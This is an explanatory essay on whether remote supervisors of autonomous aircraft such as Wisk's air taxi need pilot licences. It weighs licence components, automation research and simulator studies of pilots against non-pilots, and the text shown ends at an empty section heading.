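# Whether remote supervisors of autonomous aircraft need to be licensed pilots

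## What a remote supervisor does and what a pilot licence certifies

A remote supervisor watches one or more autonomous aircraft from the ground and can order a limited set of changes to their flights. The aircraft are autonomous in that their software flies the route and handles a defined list of failures without human steering. Wisk, a subsidiary of Boeing, is developing an autonomous air taxi with four passenger seats and no room for a pilot (Brinkmann, *Aerospace America*, 2026). Aviation regulators have to decide whether remote supervisors must first have learned to fly an aircraft from the cockpit.

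Pilots are expensive and often scarce. Annie Cheng, who manages Wisk's operations programme, told Brinkmann that operating costs fall when each aircraft no longer needs its own pilot. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* gives the limited supply of pilots as another reason for the research. The US Air Force had a shortage much earlier. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operator Qualifications* (Weeks, 2000) reports that it was 855 pilots short and forecast to be 2,000 short in 2002, yet its policy still let only pilots, and navigators with a commercial licence, fly its uncrewed aircraft.

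The case for caution is that software handles the failures its designers listed, but when something else goes wrong, the supervisor may be the last person able to act. People have long disagreed about whether flying experience would help at that moment. Weeks quotes a 1975 writer who found opinions ranging from "the man off the street" to a highly qualified pilot with an engineering background.

### Three ways to control an aircraft from the ground

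A remote supervisor can control an aircraft in three ways. The closest to ordinary flying is to use a stick and throttle. *Unmanned Aircraft* (Pestana, 2012), a NASA research pilot's account of the work, describes the ground station of the MQ-9, a large uncrewed aircraft, as having a stick, a throttle, rudder pedals and a picture from a camera in the nose. The second way is to order a heading or an altitude and leave the turning and climbing to the autopilot. The third is to place waypoints on a map, each with a position and usually an altitude, for the aircraft to follow.

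Methods of controlling an aircraft differ in how much of the work the person does. To change heading, an aircraft must roll into a bank and turn. In a light aircraft, a pilot steering by hand makes it roll by moving the control surfaces on the wings, whereas someone who sets a waypoint leaves all of this to software. *An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft* (Williams, 2007), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorted 15 uncrewed aircraft systems from nine manufacturers by how their operators controlled them. All 15 offered waypoint control. Only two, the Hunter and the Pioneer, let an operator move the control surfaces directly, and only during take-off and landing, when the operator stood outside and watched the aircraft. The Predator family, which includes the MQ-9, has a stick, but it normally commands a bank angle and a rate of climb, and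 software moves the surfaces.

Higher levels of control are easier to use but leave the operator fewer options. An operator who orders an altitude does not have to watch the altimeter and level off in time, but cannot choose how fast the aircraft climbs. Williams doubted that waypoints alone would be enough in shared airspace, because air traffic controllers ask for new headings and altitudes at short notice and editing a route can be slow. A 1991 study of airline crews, which Williams summarises, gives this doubt some support. When their route changed unexpectedly, crews in the more automated of two airliners took longer and reported a heavier workload than crews in the older type, who went back to flying by hand.

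Williams saw two remedies: giving the operator lower-level controls as well, or letting the aircraft set its own flight goals. In 2007 none of the aircraft could set its own goals. Global Hawk, a long-range reconnaissance aircraft that its crew controlled with a mouse and keyboard, followed only the route a human had entered.

### What the supervisor can order

Wisk has chosen the second remedy. Its *Creating a New Role in Aviation* explains that the company's supervisors will have no stick or rudder pedals. They can send the aircraft to another landing site, redirect it when a controller asks, or order an immediate precautionary landing, and the aircraft carries out each command by itself. Other designs might also let supervisors order the aircraft to hold in one place or return to base. A Wisk executive quoted in Aviation Week's *Wisk Aero Exec Describes Autonomy First Approach* said the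 supervisor cannot take manual control even in an emergency. If the propulsion or flight systems develop a critical fault, the aircraft starts its automatic landing without waiting for an order.

Some self-flying aircraft can still be flown by hand from the ground. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes trials in Canada of a converted two-seat aeroplane that flew itself under remote supervision, but whose remote pilot could take over with hand controls at the ground station. Flying skill is clearly useful for that. A supervisor of Wisk's aircraft would have no way to use it, so any benefit of flight training would have to come from knowledge and judgement.

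A remote pilot is the person on the ground who is legally in command of an uncrewed aircraft and can direct its flight. Wisk distinguishes its supervisors from remote pilots, but the law may not make the same distinction. The Law Commission of England and Wales (2026), in *Aviation Autonomy*, concluded that anyone who oversees an automatic flight and can change its course should count as a remote pilot, even if they step in only in exceptional cases. Under that definition, Wisk's supervisors would be remote pilots in Britain, with a commander's duties on passenger flights.

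### An ordinary flight and a lost link

On an ordinary flight in Wisk's planned service, a fleet manager schedules and plans the flight, prepares the aircraft and dispatches it, according to Wisk's *Putting the Human into Autonomous Flight with Human Oversight*. The supervisor then approves the take-off and starts the flight. The aircraft climbs, follows its route and keeps clear of other traffic, while the supervisor monitors its progress and the weather, and does the same for the other aircraft in their charge. Brinkmann reported that one supervisor oversaw three aircraft in simulations Wisk ran with NASA between two airfields about 65 kilometres apart.

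If a controller wants the aircraft on a different course, the supervisor takes the instruction and enters a command, and the aircraft flies the turn. If the landing site has closed, the supervisor picks another. Otherwise the aircraft lands with no further command. On a quiet day, the supervisor may only give one approval and handle a little radio traffic. Wisk's executive told *Aviation Week* that the company expects little direct interaction beyond such tasks.

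A supervisor cannot command the aircraft when the data link is lost. The link is the radio connection that carries commands up to the aircraft and its position and condition back down. Penn State's course page *The Command and Control Element* describes the procedure for one uncrewed helicopter. An alarm sounds at the ground station and a warning light comes on. The helicopter flies to a waypoint reserved for this event, hovers until a timer runs out, and lands itself. Meanwhile, the supervisor can warn air traffic control, keep people away from the landing place and try to restore the link, and needs to know what the aircraft will do next to do any of this. The most important choices, where to put the waypoint and how long to set the timer, are made before take-off.

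An aeroplane that loses its control link cannot hover, so it needs another plan. When NASA flew an MQ-9 over wildfires in the western United States in 2007, Pestana recalls, the FAA wanted proof that the aircraft would return by the same route if it lost its link. Controllers can keep other traffic away from an aircraft that nobody commands, as long as they know where it is going.

The same Penn State table shows why the job shouldn't be judged by one kind of failure. If the helicopter loses satellite positioning, the operator must take manual control and land it. If the tail rotor fails, the operator must take manual control and descend in autorotation, in which rising air keeps the main rotor turning. On the same helicopter, one fault can require no flying skill and another a great deal. A supervisor without a control stick cannot fly the aircraft manually, so the designers have to automate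 the response, make the fault very unlikely, or accept the crash.

### What a pilot licence contains

A pilot licence, which Americans call a pilot certificate, is government permission to fly crewed aircraft. It combines several requirements. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, lists those for the private certificate in *§ 61.103 Eligibility requirements* and *§ 61.109 Aeronautical experience*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 61.129 Aeronautical experience* (2025) lists those for flying commercially, and Pilot Institute, a training company, summarises the medical classes.

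| Part of the licence | What the United States requires | Does it involve flying? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | A knowledge test, once an instructor has certified that the applicant is ready | No |
| Flight test | A practical test, after flight training with an instructor | Yes |
| Logged hours | Private, single-engine aeroplane: 40, including 20 with an instructor and 10 solo. Commercial: 250 for aeroplanes, 150 for helicopters | Yes, apart from some simulator credit |
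| Medical fitness | For a commercial pilot, a third-class medical certificate for the flight test and a second-class one to fly for pay | No |
| Personal accountability | The holder answers to the regulator, which can suspend or revoke the certificate | No |

Only the flight test and the hours require a supervisor to learn to fly, and they take most of the time and money. They are meant to produce airmanship, the knowledge, handling skill and judgement that pilots gain from training and experience. It is hard to tell from the rule how much airmanship 250 hours will produce. For a single-engine aeroplane, the rule requires 20 hours of training in set subjects, half of it on instrument flying. For most of the remaining hours, it specifies at most the type of aircraft, who was in command and the distance flown. Up to 50 of the hours can come from a simulator or training device, or up to 100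 at a certificated training centre, so the regulator already accepts that people can gain some of this experience on the ground.

Medical fitness is not a flying skill, but its standards were set for pilots in a cockpit. Wisk points out that a wheelchair user could not qualify as an airline pilot but could do the supervisor's job perfectly well. Other fitness standards carry over easily, because a drunk or exhausted supervisor is also dangerous. The Law Commission wants it to be a crime to act as the remote pilot of an air taxi while impaired by drink or drugs.

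Remote supervisors would also take on a pilot's accountability. The Commission would make the remote pilot legally responsible for pre-flight checks even when ground staff carry them out, arguing that having one responsible person improves clarity and therefore safety. That argument applies equally to someone who has never flown an aircraft.

### Three possible requirements

Because the things a pilot licence certifies can be required separately, a regulator has more options than requiring a licence or not. It can require a full licence, which covers everything in the table.

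A regulator can instead require a remote pilot licence, which the state issues to individuals for uncrewed aircraft and which need not involve learning to fly a crewed one. The American example is the certificate under Part 107, the rules for small drones. According to the FAA's *UAS Pilot Testing, Certification and Responsibilities*, anyone who operates a small drone for purposes other than recreation needs this certificate, and applicants can be as young as 16. The rule itself, reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *107.12 Requirement for a remote pilot certificate with a small UAS rating*, lets a person without a certificate handle the controls only if a certificate holder supervises and can immediately take direct control. That condition makes little sense for an aircraft that has no direct control. A remote pilot licence can also require much more. The Law Commission recommends that remote pilots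 of air taxis hold licences that follow, as far as appropriate, the classes and ratings for pilots who fly such aircraft from on board.

The remaining choice is company qualification, in which the operating company trains and checks its own people and the state issues no personal licence. The FAA has proposed this for many drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the person responsible cannot see the aircraft. According to the FAA's fact sheet, draft Part 108 would not require a certificate for either the person who oversees the flights or the one who answers for the whole operation. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was still under review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline.

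Evidence against requiring a pilot licence is not evidence against requiring a remote pilot licence. Suppose an experiment finds that people with no training in flying crewed aircraft supervise as well as pilots do. That is a reason to doubt that flying hours are worth requiring for that task. It does not show whether an examiner independent of the employer would catch weak candidates, or whether supervisors who could lose their own licences would be more willing to keep an aircraft on the ground when the company wants it to fly. Even if pilots did better, a short course in whatever helped them might help non-pilots just as much.

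DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA as arguing that the pilot's role shrinks as aircraft become more autonomous, and that Part 108 should therefore not require airman certification. The pilot's smaller role is relevant to how much flying skill is needed, but the FAA's conclusion also removes the remote pilot licence. That conclusion further assumes that oversight of the company can replace oversight of the person.

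### Terms from the research

Studies of supervisors borrow the terms "complacency" and "automation bias" from psychology. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant, usually because it has been reliable. For example, after a thousand uneventful landings, a supervisor might stop looking at the battery reading before the next one. DSIAC's *Flight Standards for UAS in the National Air Space*, an article from a US defence information centre, says that automation reduces handling errors and allows easier standards for flight personnel, but also causes complacency. Automation bias means relying on a system's advice, or on the absence of a warning, when other available information contradicts it. For example, a supervisor might let a landing continue because the display shows the pad as clear, even though the camera shows a van parked on it.

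Skill learned in one task can help or harm performance in another, an effect called transfer of training. A pilot's practice in talking to air traffic controllers should be useful to a remote supervisor. But a pilot used to noticing engine trouble by sound and vibration may rely on those cues, which are missing on the ground.

A selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who joins them rather than what they were taught. If an air force chooses its drone operators from officers who have passed pilot training, and an army trains enlisted soldiers for the job, a gap between their accident rates may reflect who was chosen as much as what the officers learned by flying.

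## Arguments from the task: which parts of airmanship remain useful when software flies

Remote supervisors need some parts of airmanship far more than others. Pestana counted navigation, radio procedure, airspace rules, weather, emergency procedures, aircraft systems and the principles of flight as airmanship, along with judgement and flexibility. Pestana treated hand skills separately because they depend on how a person controls the aircraft, and thought they had little or no relevance for the Global Hawk crew, who use a mouse and keyboard. Pestana concluded that "pilot" has no single definition, so standards of training and proficiency depend on the method of control.

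If a supervisor can give only the commands that Wisk plans to offer, such as a diversion or an immediate landing, this is roughly how useful each part of airmanship remains.

| Part of airmanship | Can this supervisor use it? | Can people learn it without flying? |
|---|---|---|
| Handling | No | Partly, in a realistic simulator |
| Energy and aerodynamics | Yes, to judge whether the aircraft can reach a landing site | Yes, at the level the job needs |
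| Weather | Yes, to delay, divert or land | Mostly |
| Airspace and radio | Yes, on most flights | Yes, with practice |
| Systems diagnosis | Partly, because few responses are available | Mostly, on a simulator of the same aircraft |
| Judgement of risk | Yes | Disputed |

Handling is the ability to feel how an aircraft responds and make small, well-timed corrections. A supervisor who can only order a landing never uses that skill, but may still need a pilot's knowledge of energy and aerodynamics. Pilots learn that an aircraft can trade height for speed, that wind changes how far it can go, and that it stalls if it flies too slowly. Software manages the aircraft's height and speed, but the supervisor may still have to doubt its estimate that a half-empty battery will last to the next landing site against a rising headwind. That takes an understanding of how the aircraft behaves, without the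 reflexes to fly it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an influential paper on people who oversee automatic systems, similarly argues that a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but only a realistic one can teach fast and accurate reactions.

Regulators already test people on parts of airmanship without asking them to fly from a cockpit. The FAA, for example, uses a written knowledge test for its small-drone certificate. *Annotated Bibliography (1990 – 2019)* (Torrence, Nelson and colleagues, 2021), a review for the FAA of 88 works on the skills of drone crews, lists the test's topics, which include weather reports, classes of airspace, radio phraseology, emergency procedures and decision-making. The test shows that these subjects can be taught on the ground, but a small drone is much less hazardous than an air taxi, so the same amount of teaching may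 not be enough for someone supervising an air taxi. Air traffic controllers are a better precedent for the radio work, because they talk to pilots by radio and do not need a pilot licence.

Diagnosing a fault depends heavily on the particular machine. A pilot trained on a piston-engined aircraft knows about carburettor ice, which an electric aircraft cannot have. One of the drone pilots interviewed in *The Effects of Commercial Video Game Playing* (Triplett, 2008) stressed the need to understand the algorithms that fly the aircraft. Flying schools do not teach the algorithms that fly Wisk's air taxi. Diagnosis is also less useful when the supervisor has few remedies. If every serious fault leads to the same order to land, the supervisor mainly needs to recognise that the fault is serious.

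It is harder to say whether judgement of risk has to be learned by flying. A pilot told Triplett about finding a thunderstorm over the destination and having to weigh the fuel, the next airport, the likely length of the storm and the danger to everyone aboard. A remote supervisor could face the same decision with the same facts. Another pilot said that anyone who waits for all the information will decide too late, because the aircraft keeps moving while they think. People can memorise that advice in a classroom, but the two sides disagree about whether they would act on it without having flown.

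### Why unforeseen failures may favour pilots

The best argument for requiring pilots comes from Bainbridge, a psychologist who was writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, including responding to failures that nobody foresaw. The operator then has to invent a strategy, which requires a good knowledge of how the process behaves. Bainbridge argued that this knowledge develops only through using it and seeing the results. People who learn the theory in a classroom without practice will probably not understand or remember much of it.

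Someone who only monitors gets little practice at changing plans when something goes wrong. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A licensed pilot in a ground station resembles those operators, having had forecasts turn out wrong and had to change plans in the air. A non-pilot trained only on the company's displays may have seen little except the software handling problems successfully. Written procedures cannot fully make up for this lack of experience because they cannot cover every possibility. A supervisor also cannot shut down an aircraft in mid-air to think about the problem, as the operators of some plants can with their equipment.

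However, the experience Bainbridge valued was of the same plant. Wisk's air taxi has no cockpit, so nobody learns to fly it from on board. A pilot would bring knowledge of other aircraft, and the argument holds only if that knowledge carries over to failures in a new design. It probably helps with a sudden change in the wind, but is much less likely to help with a software fault that has no equivalent in a light aeroplane.

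Bainbridge's remedies, which also differ from a licence requirement, were regular practice, through manual control for part of each shift or on a simulator, and training in general problem-solving strategies. An instructor can stage rare events that the trainee does not expect. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, might need the greatest investment in training. This counts strongly against giving supervisors only a short course on the controls and a book of checklists, but it doesn't rule out a non-pilot who has spent months dealing with staged failures. Bainbridge also warned that manual skill and knowledge both fade without use, which casts doubt on a pilot who qualified years ago and has only watched screens since.

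Supporters of a licence can reasonably reply to the simulator proposal that, as Bainbridge conceded, nobody can simulate an unknown fault. A training course can include only the surprises its instructors think of, and real flying produces others. But a licence does not guarantee much experience of such surprises. A commercial candidate can complete most of the required hours in good weather in a reliable aircraft, and the rules do not require experience of a real emergency.

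A related argument is that experiencing danger improves a person's judgement. Pilots know that their own mistakes could kill them, and Pestana associated jet pilots with instincts of self-preservation and video gamers with a reset button. On this view, someone who has been frightened in the air will be quicker to cancel a doubtful flight and less inclined to treat the aircraft as a symbol on a screen. Triplett's interviewees made the more modest claim that pilot training had taught them to stay calm. The US Air Force deliberately makes part of that training stressful and has its pilots memorise the first steps for emergencies such as a spin.

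The argument is plausible, but neither Pestana nor Triplett tested it. Pilots who panic tend to leave flying, so the calmness of those who remain could be partly a selection effect. If stressful drills produce the calmness, instructors could run similar drills on the ground. Caution that pilots learned while protecting their own lives may also not persist when they supervise from an office. A pilot who has taken several risks without harm may have learned to take more.

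### Why cockpit experience may not help

Opponents of a licence requirement first point out that these supervisors will never use a pilot's handling skills. Supporters can reply that their case rests on knowledge and judgement, but they then have to explain why the state should require flying hours when it could teach and examine the knowledge directly. Their best explanation is Bainbridge's point that people do not properly understand what they have never practised.

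The next objection is that the ground station lacks the bodily cues pilots rely on. Pestana described flying an uncrewed aircraft as losing four of the five senses and most of the view. The person on the ground cannot even smell leaking fuel. A pilot told Triplett that pilots do much of landing by feel, using the sense of sinking and the side view that shows when the wheels are about to touch. In a tight turn, the pilot can judge from the shaking how close the aircraft is to its limits.

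Everyone in the ground station loses these cues, whether or not they are a pilot. The loss counts against pilots in particular only if they have come to depend on the cues and do worse without them than people who never had them. *Operator Qualification Differences between Manned and Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)* (Pagan, Astwood and Phillips, 2014), a US Navy study, argues that bodily cues keep pilots alert as well as informed, so pilots may find it harder to stay attentive at a desk. It suggests harmful transfer of training as a possible reason why human error played a larger part in accidents with the Predator, which pilots flew, than with the Shadow, which enlisted personnel flew. But the two aircraft had different controls and did different work, so the comparison cannot show that the pilots' habits were to blame.

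Pilots also have an answer to the argument about cues. They have to fly by their instruments when cloud hides the horizon, and instrument training teaches them to trust the gauges over their inner ear. A pilot who knows that a failing engine shakes may be the first to ask for a vibration reading on the display. One of Triplett's drone pilots had made up for the missing sensations by checking the instruments more thoroughly. The risk is probably greatest for pilots who have flown mostly by eye in good weather, and for any pilot in the first weeks of the new job.

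Some cockpit habits could mislead a supervisor even if the display showed everything. A pilot quoted by Triplett gave the traditional order of priorities as "aviate, navigate, communicate", which means keeping the aircraft flying before doing anything else. A supervisor of three aircraft cannot fly them by hand, so the most useful first action may be to tell a controller which way one aircraft will turn, or to check that the other two are safe. Someone used to taking over from an unreliable autopilot might also order an immediate landing when the software was already dealing with the fault. Screen layout is a smaller problem. The pilots Triplett interviewed disliked finding information in unfamiliar places, whereas a beginner has no old layout to unlearn. Training could correct all these habits, so they are a reason to retrain pilots before they supervise, not to exclude them.

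### What task analyses and interviews found

Another way to find out what a job requires is a task analysis, in which experienced workers rate a long list of tasks, skills and personal traits for importance. Torrence and colleagues found that most analyses of drone crews came from the armed forces and that research on commercial work was limited. The studies suggested that drone operators need less hand and foot coordination than pilots of crewed aircraft, but similar knowledge of aerodynamics and aircraft systems. Torrence and colleagues did not settle whether operators should have flown crewed aircraft. They said that the claim that success in the cockpit doesn't predict success with drones needed more testing.

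Two of the works they summarise come closest to the question. Barnes and colleagues, writing for the US Army in 2000, asked drone crews which mental and physical skills their jobs required. The operators who controlled the aircraft from a console did not find the flight-related tasks demanding, apart from communication, and Barnes and colleagues concluded that these operators did not need to be rated pilots. The study also covered external pilots, who steer the aircraft by eye during take-off and landing. In emergencies, experienced external pilots relied more on reasoning, while inexperienced ones relied more on their hands and eyes. This supports the view that experience improves judgement, but that experience seems to have come from flying the drone. In the other work, a 2016 chapter, Carretta and colleagues reported that teamwork, assertiveness and resourcefulness mattered more for drone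 crews than for pilots of crewed aircraft. Limb coordination was the only ability that mattered more for the pilots.

Pagan and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They took two earlier US Navy task analyses, one of drone operators and one of student pilots, and kept the items that scored above 4 out of 5 for importance. That left 42 items for the drone operators and 67 for the student pilots. The student pilots' list included 38 of the drone operators' 42 items, or 90%. Hand-eye coordination, manual dexterity and depth perception were among the items important only for the student pilots.

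The 90% overlap shows that the two jobs suit similar people, and Pagan and colleagues accept that it suggests pilots may be good candidates. But it gives very little evidence about whether a drone operator benefits from what a flying school teaches. Pagan and colleagues class 22 of the 38 shared items as non-cognitive, such as dependability, self-discipline and listening, and most of the others are general mental abilities, such as working memory. Aviation knowledge was deliberately left out of the analysis of student pilots, because the Navy wanted the analysis for choosing applicants who had yet to learn any.

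For a master's thesis at the US Air Force's graduate school, Triplett interviewed three pilots of crewed aircraft, four keen video gamers and two Predator pilots. The aim was to find out whether gamers could be candidates to fly the Predator, whose crews at the time came from crewed combat aircraft. For much of a mission, the autopilot flew and the pilot updated the route with a mouse or keyboard, but landing by hand was difficult. From the interviews, Triplett identified six piloting skills that Predator pilots did not use or used differently, including sensing a change in the aircraft's performance and scanning the sky around it. Triplett found a large overlap between gamers and Predator pilots in attention, teamwork and handling several streams of information. Apart from weapons, the largest gap was in knowledge of flight systems and the particular aircraft. Triplett thought a small amount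 of flight training would close this gap and that flight simulator games would also help.

The interviews help describe the job, but they are weak evidence about who does it best. Only two of the nine people had flown the Predator operationally, and both had first been pilots of crewed aircraft, so neither could say from experience what it was like to start without that background. The other seven had only tried a landing simulation, at least six months earlier. The overlap between pilots and gamers also depended on how Triplett matched their words. The pilots used standard aviation terms, while the gamers told stories that Triplett had to interpret. Triplett treated "persistence" in a gamer as equivalent to "discipline" in a pilot, and "pattern recognition" as equivalent to "visual capability". Another researcher might have paired them differently and found a smaller overlap.

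All such lists reflect the jobs and opinions of the people who supply them. Torrence and colleagues summarise one survey of 58 people with experience of drones weighing up to 500 pounds. Most said their own kind of small-drone flying did not require a pilot certificate. They may be right about those aircraft, but their answer doesn't establish whether supervising an air taxi requires one. In another survey, pilots of crewed aircraft and air traffic controllers were more likely to say that large drones might need separate airspace. The military crews who rated most of the lists did not carry passengers, and many had to control their aircraft much more directly than Wisk's supervisors will.

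A high rating for importance also does not show that a skill distinguishes good operators from poor ones. Torrence and colleagues report that Barron and colleagues compared US Air Force drone pilots' test scores with their supervisors' ratings over three years. None of the mental aptitude tests predicted the ratings over the whole period, but conscientiousness and emotional stability did. The sample was small, and a supervisor's rating does not measure how someone handles an emergency. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a list of important abilities as a list of entry requirements. Most of the lists also give no minimum level, so they cannot show whether a supervisor needs to know as much about weather as an airline captain or only enough to pass a short exam.

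### How many accidents could pilots avoid?

A simple calculation helps to identify what the two sides disagree about:

accidents avoided = flights × rate of events needing human judgement × (pilots' success rate − non-pilots' success rate)

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a company makes a million flights, and one flight in 100,000 produces an event that the software cannot handle without human judgement. The supervisors then face ten events. If pilots deal successfully with 90% of them and non-pilots with 80%, pilots have one accident and non-pilots have two, so requiring pilots avoids one accident. Each of the other rows of the table changes one assumption.

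| Assumption | Events | Pilots' success | Non-pilots' success | Accidents avoided by using pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 90% | 80% | 1 |
| Ten million flights | 100 | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| One event per million flights | 1 | 90% | 80% | 0.1 |
| One event per 10,000 flights | 100 | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Better-trained non-pilots | 10 | 90% | 88% | 0.2 |
| No difference | 10 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
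| Cockpit habits do harm | 10 | 85% | 90% | −0.5 |

The number of flights and the rate of events determine how much is at stake, but only the difference in success between pilots and non-pilots determines whether the effect is a benefit or a harm. The arguments about broad knowledge, danger and misleading habits concern that difference. The row for better-trained non-pilots matters most for policy, because the fair comparison is with non-pilots who have taken the best available course for the job.

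The rate of events is also open to dispute before a service begins, but the company can measure it once flights start. Better software should lower the rate, but Bainbridge's argument implies that the remaining events may be harder, which could widen the gap between pilots and non-pilots. Suppose the rate falls to one event per million flights while the gap triples to 30 percentage points. Pilots would then avoid 0.3 accidents per million flights, still fewer than in the starting case. Better software would increase the number of accidents pilots avoid only if the gap grew faster than the events became rarer.

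The formula leaves out accidents that supervisors cause by intervening when they should have left the software alone. It also treats every failure of judgement as an accident, although many would cause a delay at most. A fuller version would need to estimate harmful interventions separately for each group.

Measuring the difference in a working service would take a very long time. Researchers need about 200 events per group to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If one event occurs every 100,000 flights, the two groups together would need 40 million flights. To get an answer sooner, researchers have to create the events in a simulator.

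## Simulator experiments in which the operator flies the aircraft

Simulators can stage rare events, but steering accuracy is the easiest thing to measure in them. Several experiments have compared how accurately pilots and non-pilots steer. The results matter most for aircraft like the Predator, which the operator steers with a stick, and are only indirect evidence about supervisors who cannot steer.

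### Learning to fly a simulated Predator

The fullest comparison is *Impact of Prior Flight Experience on Learning Predator UAV Operator Skills*, by Schreiber, Lyon, Martin and Confer for the US Air Force Research Laboratory in 2002. They recruited seven groups, ranging from experienced Predator pilots to university students who planned to join the air force but had never flown. McCarley and Wickens describe the procedure in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*. Participants practised basic manoeuvres and landings until they reached a set standard, and the researchers counted their attempts. Participants then flew 30 reconnaissance missions and were scored on how long they kept the aircraft's camera on the target.

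The simulator was realistic. Ball, Gluck and colleagues report in *Comparing Three Variants of a Computational Process Model of Basic Aircraft Maneuvering* that the air force had also used the simulator's model of how the Predator flies to train its Predator pilots. In the reconnaissance task, participants had to film a ground target through a small break in the clouds, so they had to plan a flight path as well as hold the aircraft steady.

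The table lists the differences McCarley and Wickens report between groups. The T-38 and T-1 are jets the air force uses to train pilots.

| Group | Practice needed to reach the standard | Time with the camera on target |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced Predator pilots | Least | High |
| Air force pilots selected to fly the Predator | Less than T-1 graduates | High |
| Recent T-38 graduates | Not clearly different from selected pilots or T-1 graduates | High |
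| Recent T-1 graduates | More than selected pilots and civilian instrument students | Below the three groups above, but above non-pilots |
| Civilian students who had just finished instrument training | Less than T-1 graduates | Below the top three groups, with no reported advantage over non-pilots |
| New private pilots | Not clearly different from selected pilots or T-1 graduates | Below the top three groups, with no reported advantage over non-pilots |
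| Students who had never flown | Most | Below all four air force groups |

Flying experience clearly helped people to learn, but the non-pilots reached the standard too, so the benefit at this stage was that pilots needed less practice. The time this saved may be small compared with the time it takes to learn to fly. In the version of the basic task that Ball and colleagues used, each attempt lasted between 70 and 100 seconds. If a non-pilot needed 100 extra attempts (an invented figure), those would take less than three hours in the simulator, while a private licence takes at least 40 hours of flying. Landings take longer to practise, but not by enough to make up the difference.

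The reconnaissance result is better evidence that flying experience helps. Everyone had met the same standard by then, yet the non-pilots kept the camera on target for less time than any of the air force groups. Perhaps people who steer out of habit have more attention left for planning where the aircraft should go next. But McCarley and Wickens report no such advantage for the two civilian groups, which weakens the case for a licence, because an aviation regulator would require a civilian one. The air force pilots had also passed a course that weaker candidates fail, so some of their lead may be a selection effect.

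The same problem affects the comparison of the two jets. Schreiber and colleagues suggested that T-38 graduates did better on the missions than T-1 graduates because the T-38 performs more like the Predator. But if the air force sends its stronger students to the T-38, those students might have done better whichever jet they had flown.

*Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Medical Certification Requirements* (Williams, 2007), another report for the FAA, points out that the experiment tested only stick-and-rudder skill. It did not test communication or airspace management, which are more useful to a remote supervisor. It also did not show whether simulator training would have helped as much as flying. To find out, researchers would have to give non-pilots a substantial simulator course before the test.

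### The claim that 150 to 200 hours are enough

Aviation Today's *Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005) says that 150 to 200 flying hours gave most pilots the stick-and-rudder skills for basic Predator manoeuvres and landings. The article took the figure from a report that cited an Air Force Research Laboratory study, probably the one by Schreiber and colleagues, because the tasks match. People often repeat a broader version, that 150 to 200 hours are enough and further hours bring little. The original claim does not mean that 100 hours would have been too few, or that 200 hours are enough to learn good judgement about weather.

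The differences between the groups do not reveal a threshold either. New private pilots can have as few as 40 hours, yet they did not need significantly more practice than the air force pilots selected for the Predator. The T-1 graduates had trained on a military jet and still needed more practice than the civilian instrument students. The type of training may therefore have mattered more than the number of hours flown. In the basic task that Ball and colleagues describe, the simulator blacks out the camera view so the pilot must fly by instruments alone, as the instrument students had just learned to do. A better test for a threshold would compare people who had trained on the same aircraft but stopped after different numbers of hours.

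There is better evidence that extra flying hours do little to improve steering. Aviation Today reported that experienced pilots did not significantly outperform less experienced ones on basic simulated tasks, and Williams concluded that people with different kinds of flying experience, other than on the Predator, performed about equally well. These findings make it hard to justify the 250 hours required for an American commercial aeroplane licence as a way of teaching people to steer a drone. Defenders of the requirement would have to show that the later hours improve something else.

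### What a good pilot knows

Ball and colleagues investigated why experts fly the simulated Predator better than beginners by writing three versions of a program that imitated a person at the controls. The program read one instrument, retrieved the value it should show, compared the two and adjusted the controls if necessary. Each cycle took between half a second and one second, roughly as long as a person takes.

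The program had to fly seven manoeuvres. In the simplest, it slowed the aircraft from 67 to 62 knots at a constant rate over 60 seconds while holding its height and heading. The most complex involved changing speed, height and heading together over 90 seconds. Ball and colleagues scored each of these three quantities by its root-mean-square deviation from the ideal flight:

deviation = √(average of (actual value − ideal value)²)

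Squaring the errors makes one large mistake count for more than several small ones. Ball and colleagues then put the three deviations on a common scale and added them, so a lower total meant better flying.

The versions differed in what they knew and where they looked:

- **Results only.** This version watched speed, height and heading, and corrected them when they were wrong. It also knew what bank angle to use, because the instructions given to human participants include it.
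- **Settings.** This version also knew which control settings produce which results. For example, raising the nose by 3 degrees and running the engine at 4,300 revolutions per minute keeps the Predator level at 67 knots.
- **Settings with focus.** This version had the same knowledge, but when a setting was badly wrong, it kept watching that one instrument until it had put the setting right.

Each version flew every manoeuvre 20 times. The settings version was significantly better than the results-only version on six of the seven manoeuvres. On many attempts, the results-only version flew so badly that the aircraft was in danger of becoming unstable. An aircraft's speed and height respond to the controls only after a delay, so a beginner who watches only those often overcorrects, first one way and then the other. Someone who knows the right settings can avoid this by putting the controls in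 about the right place and making small changes from there. The version with focus did better than the settings version on five manoeuvres. Its average score across all seven was close to that of seven human experts, although Ball and colleagues left out the experts' failed attempts.

The models suggest that much of the difference between good and bad flying comes from knowing a few numbers that would fit on a card. These numbers apply only to the Predator, so a pilot of another aircraft would not know them either. But that pilot would know the method of choosing a setting, holding it and then checking the result. This may partly explain why pilots learned faster in Schreiber and colleagues' experiment. Instructors could teach the method to non-pilots in a simulator.

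But people need practice to apply a rule that a program can apply perfectly as soon as someone writes it in. The models did not learn, and they could not feel the throttle. One expert in an earlier test rarely looked at the engine speed, and Ball and colleagues thought the expert may have judged it by the feel of the throttle. The researchers did not compare the results-only version with human beginners, whose performance varied too much from one attempt to the next. So the models show that this knowledge can make a large difference, but not how much of the gap between real pilots and non-pilots it explains.

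### Model-aircraft hobbyists and video game players

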